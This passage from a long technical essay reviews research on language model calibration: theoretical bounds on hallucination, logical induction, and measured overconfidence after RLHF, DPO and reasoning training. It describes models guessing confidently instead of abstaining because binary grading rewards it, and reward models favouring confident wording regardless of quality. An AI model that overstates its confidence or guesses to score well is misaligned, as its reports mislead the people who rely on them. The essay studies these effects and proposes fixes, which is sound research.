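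A model can also answer an open question without any reasoning. Most mathematicians expect Goldbach's conjecture to be true, and a model trained on enough of their writing can easily predict that it will answer "yes". It would therefore pass the test in which an experimenter trains a small add-on to predict the model's answers from the question alone. If 95% of the texts that take a position support the conjecture, the theory predicts that the model will answer "yes" about 95% of the time. The model is then calibrated to mathematicians' opinion, and this calibration is only as good a guide to the truth as their opinion is.

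Passing the add-on test is therefore weaker evidence on an open question than on trivia. The experimenter would learn that the model has a stable, predictable view, but she would still need some reason to think that such views tend to be right.

### Scoring on documents the model has not read yet

There is good reason to think that training teaches more than opinions. A model that goes through its text only once is scored on each document before learning from it. So when a document reports something new, confident mistakes about it raise the loss, and training reduces such mistakes.

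In a large set of conjectures, 70% of writers might expect each one to hold when only 60% of them do. Occasionally a document announces that someone has proved or refuted one. A model that carried the writers' 70% over to these announcements would have an average loss of 0.696 nats, compared with 0.673 for a model that gave 60%. Giving 60% doesn't require any way to tell which conjectures hold. Training should therefore teach the model to give about 60% in an announcement, however optimistic the writers were. If this is right, a base model prompted with the opening of such an announcement could forecast better than the writers it learned from.

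Counting documents overstates the amount of this training. If fifty documents report the same proof, only the first tests the model before it has learned the result, and the other forty-nine mostly reward recall. Documents may also come in random order, so the model may be trained on the proof before any of the speculation about it. The amount of training depends on how many separate claims the text settles, which may be few in a young field like alignment.

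Still, the reply removes the simplest version of the objection. A model trained this way has practised on questions whose answers it had not read, and its loss depended on whether its answers were true, insofar as the announcements were correct. The difficulty is that all of those questions were eventually answered.

### Claims that no document settles

Suppose later documents in the training text settle 400 of 1,000 open claims, and 60% of those 400 turn out to be true. Of the 600 that no document settles, 30% are true, although nobody knows this. A model gives every claim a 60% probability of being true.

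| | Claims | True | Share true | Model's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the text | 400 | 240 | 60% | 60% | none |
| Never settled | 600 | 180 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 42% | 60% | 18 points |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the settled claims but 30 points too high on the unsettled ones. No training signal shows this error, because no document reports how the unsettled claims turned out. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, the best single probability for all 1,000 claims would be 42%, but training would push the model away from it, because the loss on the settled claims is 0.738 nats at 42% and 0.673 nats at 60%.

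The two groups might differ this much for ordinary reasons. A claim that something exists, such as a training method that makes a model hide its goals from evaluators, is proved when a researcher finds one, but a long search that finds nothing usually leaves it unsettled. True claims of this kind are therefore overrepresented among the settled ones, as in the table. Among settled claims that something always holds, false ones are overrepresented instead. One failure refutes the claim that a safety method works in every deployment, but no number of successes proves it, so a model that learned from the settled cases would be too doubtful about the rest.

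A model might get the unsettled claims right anyway. People have written a great deal about such selection effects, and a capable model could apply what they wrote and lower its estimate. But its training loss would be the same if it didn't. The reply about unread documents and this limit to it are deductions from how training works, not experimental findings. The figures in the table are invented, and the real difference between settled and unsettled claims could be much smaller or much larger.

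The multicalibration argument doesn't help with claims that no document settles. Even if a model could perfectly predict which claims would remain open, it would have no outcomes from which to learn a separate probability for them. It could only extend a pattern from the settled claims, and nobody has checked whether that pattern holds for the open ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorists can work out what a calibrated model must do with one kind of unanswered question, the kind about arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala study these facts, which no rule can determine. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. Someone who has not read about this lunch cannot work out that it happened.

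The setting deliberately favours the model. The training text consists of $n$ independent documents with no errors and at most one such fact in each, and the world does not change. The proof relies on an estimate by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next observation will be something new. If half of the lunch posts in the training text report a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of future lunch posts will report lunches the model has never read about.

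A calibrated model therefore has to put about half of its probability on lunches it hasn't seen. It can't tell the real ones from the invented ones, and there are vastly more ways to invent a lunch than there are real lunches. So about half of the lunch posts it writes will be false. In the simplest form of the theorem, with probability at least 99% over training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; MF - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

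Here $MF$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. The theorem assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. With a million posts, $MF = 0.5$, and a miscalibration of 0.02, the bound is about 0.47, because the fraction in the middle is tiny.

In this theorem, Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability around $z$ make up, on average, a share $z$ of naturally occurring text. Calibration in this sense is agreement with text, as in the 70-to-30 example, and it coincides with truth only because they assume that the text contains no errors.

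The model can write these false posts without being overconfident, because it gives each particular invented lunch a minute probability. If someone asked it many times what Alexa Wilkins ate, its answers should vary. Kalai and colleagues found something similar when they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Someone who saw only one of those dates might believe it, but repeated sampling shows that the model did not have the answer.

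Training can therefore produce calibrated uncertainty about arbitrary facts that no document contains, such as what someone ate for lunch or when they were born. The argument about unread documents applies to these facts because the training text keeps supplying new examples that resemble the unrecorded ones. We have no comparable reason to expect calibration on open research questions.

### Generating answers and recognising valid ones

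Kalai and colleagues extend the result from arbitrary facts to errors in general by comparing the task of generating a valid answer with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They show that a base model that rarely makes errors would also have to judge answers well, so whatever makes judging hard makes errors in generation unavoidable.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and assume again that the training text contains no errors. The judging task presents a valid text half of the time and a random error the other half. The base model can act as a judge if we accept every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Call the set of accepted texts $A$, and write $p$ for the frequencies in real text and $\hat p$ for the model's probabilities. Twice the judge's error rate is then

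$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} = \bigl(1 - p(A)\bigr) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

The last term covers errors that the judge accepts. Each of them has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. The other term covers valid texts that the judge rejects. Let $\delta$ be the difference between $p(A)$ and $\hat p(A)$. Then $1 - p(A)$ is at most $1 - \hat p(A) + \delta$, and the probability the model places outside $A$ goes either to errors or to valid texts. The valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Adding everything up and rearranging gives

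$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error. The calibration term $\delta$ is the same difference between two totals that, in the nudging argument of the previous section, goes to zero when training has made every helpful nudge. If $\delta$ is small, a model that cannot recognise errors has to produce them.

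For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates, and the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". If there are ten million training examples and 20% of them are birthdays that appear only once, the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts gives an error rate of at least 15.3%, minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.4%, so this lower bound is fairly tight. The errors are unavoidable only for a model that has to stay calibrated to the text. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make none.

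Many open questions in alignment ask for a yes or a no, and the bound above is useless for them. With one right and one wrong answer, the term $|V|/|E|$ equals 1 and cancels everything else. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option among $C$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type could reach when judging whether answers are right or wrong. With two options, the factor in front of opt is 1, so if no model of that type can tell the right answer from the wrong one better than chance, at least half of the generated answers will be wrong.

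This version of the theorem does not involve calibration. Compare a model that gives 50% to each of two answers on every question with one that always gives 95% to one answer, when that answer is right only half of the time. Both generate wrong answers half of the time, but the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 45 points. The theorem applies equally to both. It can show that a model will often be wrong on questions whose answers it has no way of knowing, but not whether the model's confidence will reflect that error rate.

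### Facts that follow a rule

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make mistakes about facts that follow a learnable rule, such as $572 < 120523$. Even if no document states this comparison, a model that learns the rule from the many other comparisons in the training text will get it right. When models do fail on such questions, Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor model, meaning that either no model of that type can represent the rule or this one has learned it badly. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot use the word "She" to decide whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of this sentence are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1,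 a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning model is better suited to the task.

Open research questions don't fit neatly among either arbitrary facts or questions that general principles can answer. Experiments and theory provide evidence about whether an agent would keep accepting correction, so the answer isn't arbitrary in the way that what someone ate for lunch is. A model that had learned the right general principles might well answer correctly. But a rule can fit every settled case and still fail on the unsettled ones. For example, if every safety method that worked on small models has also worked on somewhat larger ones, a model may learn that this always happens, and training will not correct that belief until someone documents an exception.

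Some facts also follow from known rules but take too much computation to derive. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. Goldbach's conjecture may be another case, if the axioms of arithmetic settle it through a proof that nobody has found. A reasoner that knows the rules still needs sensible probabilities for consequences it hasn't worked out.

### Logical induction

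*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed theory of such probabilities. Ordinary probability theory cannot handle them because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of all their consequences. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of $1 + 1 = 2$.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 100 cents for a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth 100 cents if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians filing machine-checked proofs, adds new theorems every day. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices, and their running time is at most polynomial in $n$. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment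 of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded over all those assignments while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit, and the paper constructs one that a computer could in principle run.

The logical induction criterion resembles local loss optimality. A base model is calibrated if no simple adjustment lowers its loss, and a logical inductor is calibrated because no efficient trader can profit from its mistakes. But the inductor's calibration has been proved only for an idealised algorithm, and the corresponding claim about trained networks is a conjecture.

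For sentences that the axioms eventually decide, the guarantees are strong. The price of every provable sentence goes to 100 cents and the price of every refutable one goes to zero. Prices can also run far ahead of the proofs. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. The statement that it does so on input $n$ has a proof, but only by running the program, which may take far longer than $n$ days. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor nevertheless gives the statement a probability near 1 by day $n$. If $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ is any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, then

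$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1.$$

When there is no efficient way to predict the answers, the inductor learns how often each answer occurs. For example, it assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7.

The calibration theorem covers sequences of sentences that are all decidable. Among the sentences to which the inductor assigns a probability of around 80%, the share that are true converges to 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it may not converge, using a sequence in which the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on a digit of π that nobody can predict. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true.

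Another theorem shows that the condition is unnecessary when feedback comes quickly enough. If an efficient program can determine whether the earlier sentences were true before the inductor prices the next one, the average difference between price and truth value goes to zero. This result is close to a formal version of the argument about unread documents, and it depends on outcomes in the same way.

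All of these results hold only in the limit, so even for decidable sentences the theory does not guarantee a good probability on any particular day. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The known bounds on how quickly a logical inductor improves are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

The calibration theorems do not apply to sentences that the axioms never decide, because a trader counts as exploiting the market only if its possible losses are limited. Suppose a trader values an undecidable sentence at less than 60 cents and sells a share at that price. In some of the consistent assignments the sentence is true and the trader loses 40 cents, and no later proof rules those assignments out. If the trader makes a similar bet on a new sentence every day, its possible losses grow without limit. It then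 does not count as exploiting the market, however well it chooses its bets, and nothing forces the price to change.

When no document gives the answer, the main thing the theory still requires is that prices be consistent with each other. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but don't prove either one. Prices of 20 and 30 cents cannot last, because a trader could buy one share of each for 50 cents and be certain that together they are worth at least 100 cents. But prices of 20 and 80 cents would be acceptable, and so would 80 and 20.

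The price of a single undecidable sentence also can't converge to 0 or to 100 cents. If the shortest program that prints the sentence $\phi$ has a length of $\kappa(\phi)$ bits, its limiting probability satisfies

$$C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) \;\le\; 1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

for some fixed positive constant $C$. For a sentence of 100 bits, the lower limit is $C$ times about $10^{-30}$, so nearly every probability is allowed.

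Axioms that leave a sentence undecidable are compatible with either answer, whereas observation could in principle settle an open question about AI. An agent that reflects on its goals, for example, will either keep accepting correction or stop, and watching it would settle a bet on which it does. But until somebody builds and observes such an agent, a reasoner that learns only from settled bets has no more evidence about the question than the logical inductor has about an undecidable sentence.

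## Measured calibration before and after post-training

The theory predicts that base models should be roughly calibrated when they answer short questions directly, but it gives no reason to expect the same of models trained on rewards. In tests on questions with known answers, base models have mostly been as well calibrated as the theory predicts, while post-trained models are often overconfident. The size of their error depends on how developers trained them and which measure of confidence is used.

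### Early results

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and recorded the token probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Nakkiran and colleagues exempt from their theory, as long as they could see the options before choosing.

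Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last answer option. The 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, even when given twenty solved examples. This matters for open questions, where the right answer may not have been proposed yet.

For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge its own written answers and measured P(True), the probability it gave to the label "True". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

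Kadavath et al. (2022) also trained models to predict P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. For each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, they sampled 30 answers and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were right. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often not on other kinds of task. The results for the largest model include AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

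| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Final word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

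The model trained on trivia discriminated very well between arithmetic problems it would get right and those it would get wrong, but its calibration did not transfer. Its Brier score on arithmetic, where lower is better, was more than four times as high as it was after training on arithmetic as well. On LAMBADA, the model assigned uniformly low probabilities, and its score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question.

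The bottom row is the most relevant to questions without known answers, because neither training set included GSM8K. (Its Brier scores make the model look better than it is, because the model got most of these problems wrong and gave them a low P(IK).) After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident on GSM8K. After training on all four tasks, it was better calibrated but overconfident. P(IK)'s performance on the training tasks alone was therefore not enough to predict whether the model would be overconfident or underconfident on GSM8K.

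Both papers that suggested post-training might harm calibration are from this period. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with a high predicted reward. The resulting models looked very miscalibrated. But raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order, largely corrected this on three evaluations. Since one setting worked for all three, the training had apparently distorted the models' probabilities in a consistent way.

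OpenAI published a similar comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the probabilities the base model gave the four options closely matched how often those options were right, and post-training made the match significantly worse. The two versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so forgetting the answers does not explain the post-trained model's overconfidence. The comparison covered only one model and one type of question, and OpenAI has not released the base model for others to test.

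### Open-ended answers in 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on a much larger scale, with more than 650 evaluations of openly available models from families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets contain factual questions: TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. The other two contain math problems: GSM8K, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level problems.

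Each prompt began with five solved examples and asked the model to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought). Sampled confidence was based on 50 answers to each question, drawn at temperature 1. Another language model extracted the short answer from full sentences and grouped factual answers by meaning, while short and step-by-step mathematical answers needed only text matching. The model was counted as right if its most common answer matched the reference answer. Most evaluations covered up to 10,000 questions.

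Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in a phrase or in a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts for models that can anticipate the meaning of their answer before generating the wording. This held for mathematics as well as trivia. A base model that has to answer a word problem immediately will often be wrong, but the level of agreement among its samples roughly matches its accuracy.

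The mathematical results suggest that calibration extends beyond answers stated in the training text. The answer to a newly written word problem is rarely there, so a model has to derive it or guess. But developers may have trained on these problems, which weakens the evidence. OpenAI, for example, included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. All four datasets also have answer keys, and people wrote most of the questions knowing the answers.

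Post-trained models did worse in many of the settings, and were usually overconfident. Since a base model and the commercial model built from it may differ in many ways, the most informative comparison follows a single model, Mistral-7B, through two stages of post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce demonstrations of good answers, using the same log loss as pretraining. After this stage alone, the model was still fairly well calibrated. After the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, because only the first stage uses a proper scoring rule. However, this is only one model, and the two stages also used different data.

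Chain of thought made even base models underconfident on the mathematics datasets. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its most common answer is then right on all 100 problems, but makes up only 60% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues saw roughly this on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had a weak lead. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. So we can't fix these models by always adjusting their confidence in the same direction.

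Larger base models were no better calibrated than small ones when answering directly. As training details are often secret, Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This differs from the multiple-choice results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time. Part of the reason for the difference between question formats may be that small models have trouble matching options to letters, which open-ended questions don't require.

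Nakkiran and colleagues used the same 50 samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share, which makes models look slightly more confident than they are. This bias could account for some of the overconfidence after post-training, but not for the large differences between versions of one model.

### Whether a model can predict its own answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran the add-on test, which should show which base models will be miscalibrated. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K with all three answer styles. For each of the 15 combinations of model and answer style, they trained an add-on on answers sampled from the model, then measured its shortfall on 2,000 held-out questions. The shortfall is the add-on's log loss minus the entropy of the model's answers, so it is zero if the add-on predicts the distribution of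 answers perfectly.

Calibration error was small where the shortfall was small. Both were large for the five combinations with chain of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The five chain-of-thought cases are not very strong evidence for the mechanism, because any other difference between long reasoning and direct answers would produce the same correlation. The smallest model is a better test because it did not reason step by step, yet it still failed to predict its own answers and was poorly calibrated. But it is a single exception in a single model family, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

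### How rewards sharpen a distribution

The overconfidence of post-trained models follows from a standard formula for reward training. Developers usually want a model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the model they started with. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's, and $r(y)$ the expected reward. Training then tries to maximise

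$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. If we set the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, and require the probabilities to add up to one, we get

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The adjustments in Theorem 7 have the same form. They can't lower a calibrated model's log loss, but they can still raise its reward.

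Take a large group of questions on which a calibrated base model gives one answer probability 0.6 and another 0.4. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model has no way to tell which of these questions are the exceptions, so the expected rewards of the two answers are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first answer go from 1.5 to

$$1.5 \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = 1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1,$$

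which is a probability of 0.92. The first answer is still right only 60% of the time, so a calibrated model has become overconfident by 32 points. A heavier penalty does less damage. With $\beta = 1$ the probability would rise only to 0.65, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it would rise to 0.99.

The training achieved its aim, raising the share of sampled answers that are right from 52% to 58%, because the model now gives its better guess more often. This helps a user who sees one answer, but someone who samples the model repeatedly to estimate its confidence will now get a misleading number.

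The formula may also explain why a single temperature restored calibration on several evaluations. If the base model splits 0.9 to 0.1 on a second group of questions, the same training pushes the 0.9 above 0.9999. Applying a temperature of 5.5 to both groups then returns the favoured answers' probabilities to about 0.61 and 0.86, close to where they began. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of only 2.5, which would fit milder training, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

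DPO has the same optimum as reward training with this penalty but needs no separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning has no such term and keeps the log loss, which is consistent with the results for Mistral-7B. Real training stops before the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change much more reliably than its size. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule for the model's stated confidence to the reward, which changes the incentive.

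### Grading that rewards guessing

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else also discourages abstaining, because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that a test-taker maximizing its expected score under such grading should never abstain, whatever it believes about the answer. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

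A check of ten popular benchmarks found that nine give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and SWE-bench, which grades software patches. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10 and may give partial credit, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers compete on these benchmarks, where a model that guesses when unsure will tend to outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains.

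Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −1. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because one more specialised test of made-up facts would have little influence on developers who mostly care about the main leaderboards.

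This argument explains well why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains poorly calibrated probabilities less well. If a model gives its best guess and adds that it is only 30% sure, a grader that scores only the answer will neither reward nor penalize the stated confidence. If post-training also inflates stated confidence, something else must be causing it.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

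Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found one such pressure in the reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, which tests how well reward models agree with known preferences, and added a line to each answer with a confidence score, either high (a random integer from 7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Then they compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score.

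The scores were random, so they were unrelated to answer quality. The reward models still consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other copy, both for answers the benchmark marks as good and for those it marks as bad. When the bad answer in a pair had the high score and the good answer had the low one, the reward models rated the bad answer higher much more often than they had without scores.

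Language models trained against rewards of this kind became more overconfident. Leng and colleagues asked two models, one trained with RLHF and the other with DPO, for their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, before and after this preference training. Both models used a fairly wide range of scores before training and gave mostly high ones afterwards. In the researchers' own training runs on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and discrimination. The experiment on identical answers shows the reward model's bias directly. It is a fairly good inference that this bias caused the overconfidence, because replacing the biased reward model improved calibration.

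The replacement reward model learned to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. With it, RLHF on Llama3-8B produced an ECE 6.44 points lower on GSM8K than ordinary RLHF, and accuracy 2.73 points higher. A second method keeps the old reward model but removes the confidence score before grading. If $\hat r$ is the resulting reward, $\bar r$ a running average of past rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

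$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

This penalises confidence in a below-average answer. But the expression is linear in $s$, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that fully optimised it would output 100% whenever the expected reward was above average and 0% otherwise. The method lowered ECE in the experiments, probably in part because training stopped well short of that point.

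### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. The evidence is mixed on whether these models are especially overconfident.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary post-trained versions of the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for instance, GLM-Z1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029, against 0.084 for its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4. Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains, because on another set of factual questions GLM-Z1 had the lower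 ECE even though it was right 57% of the time and GLM-4 64%.

The researchers attribute the reasoning models' better calibration to trying alternatives, checking and backtracking. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and got worse when the researchers removed those steps from the text. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompts included examples of this kind of reasoning. Asking a model to think about its confidence helped much less.

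In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five benchmarks, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models were well calibrated on tasks that mostly required recalling facts, but poorly calibrated on tasks that required expertise, such as graduate-level science. More reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong.

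Most of this conflict arises because the papers make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues show that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary post-trained ones, whereas Mei and colleagues show that reasoning models are still not well calibrated. Yoon and colleagues' results are compatible with both claims. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, OR1-Preview had the lowest (best) Brier score of the reasoning models, 0.275, compared with 0.416 for its ordinary counterpart. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a program would get by giving 50% confidence every time.

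The disagreement about longer reasoning is harder to resolve. Yoon and colleagues stopped a model at different points in one chain of thought, while Mei and colleagues changed how much reasoning the model could do in total. High confidence on wrong answers is also an imperfect measure of calibration, since a calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to every answer gives 90% to its mistakes too. A more informative test would compare the full calibration curve at each level of effort, using the same models and prompts.

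Mei and colleagues also had the models look for flaws in their first round of reasoning and then estimate the probability that the original answer was right. The more critical versions of this check improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer therefore has to test the check on each model, using questions with known answers, before relying on it.

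We can't tell from these results whether reasoning training preserves the calibration of base models. Neither paper has a base model in its main comparison, and both study stated confidence, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues study sampled confidence. The two measures could differ, since a model might well give the same answer in 95 of 100 samples and still write, after reasoning about how it could be wrong, that it is 70% sure.

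Outsiders can rarely make a full comparison of calibration before and after post-training for the most capable models, because closed laboratories seldom release their base models and, as Mei and colleagues note, closed reasoning models generally don't give users access to token probabilities. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained descendant without changing either model's parameters, but only someone with access to both models can do this. The results above come from models released in early 2025 or before, so their exact figures may not carry over to newer ones. Overconfidence was still a subject of research in June 2026, when *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) appeared.

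### Rewards on questions with no answer key

When a program can check the answer, reward training at least favours right answers. Nobody can write such a program for a question like whether an agent would keep accepting correction after reflecting on its goals. If post-training includes such questions, the reward has to come from a person's approval or a model that predicts it.

The sharpening formula works the same way with approval as with correctness. Suppose a base model gives two answers to an open question equal probability, and raters approve of the first 70% of the time and the second 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 88%. The raters may prefer it because it has better arguments, or because it is clearer or more reassuring. Its truth affects the result only to the extent that raters can recognize it.

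On some questions, raters can tell whether an answer is correct, and their approval is then a better training signal than the training text. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but OpenAI found large improvements after RLHF. Raters who recognize the misconceptions in that test can mark them down. Raters may also know that a question is open, and could reward a model for saying so. A post-trained model might then be more likely than its base model to say that nobody knows the answer.

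But a rater who knows that a question is open still doesn't know whether 30% or 80% is the better estimate. The calibrated reward model of Leng and colleagues has the same limitation, since it uses no answer key and treats the answers people chose as deserving high confidence. On GSM8K, people's choices tend to match the right answers, and the remaining errors show up in the ECE. On an open question, the same training would teach a model to be confident in whatever raters prefer, with no outcome to measure the error against.

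## Training confidence on scored outcomes and testing whether it transfers

Rewarding a model only for right answers does not train it to report its confidence accurately. Where right answers exist, developers can train this by scoring the model's confidence too. Models trained this way become much better calibrated on questions like those in training, and some of the improvement carries over to other subjects. It is harder to say how much would carry over to questions nobody can score.

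### A reward that favours honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have a model reason about a question, answer it, and then state its confidence $q$ in the answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty on the confidence:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

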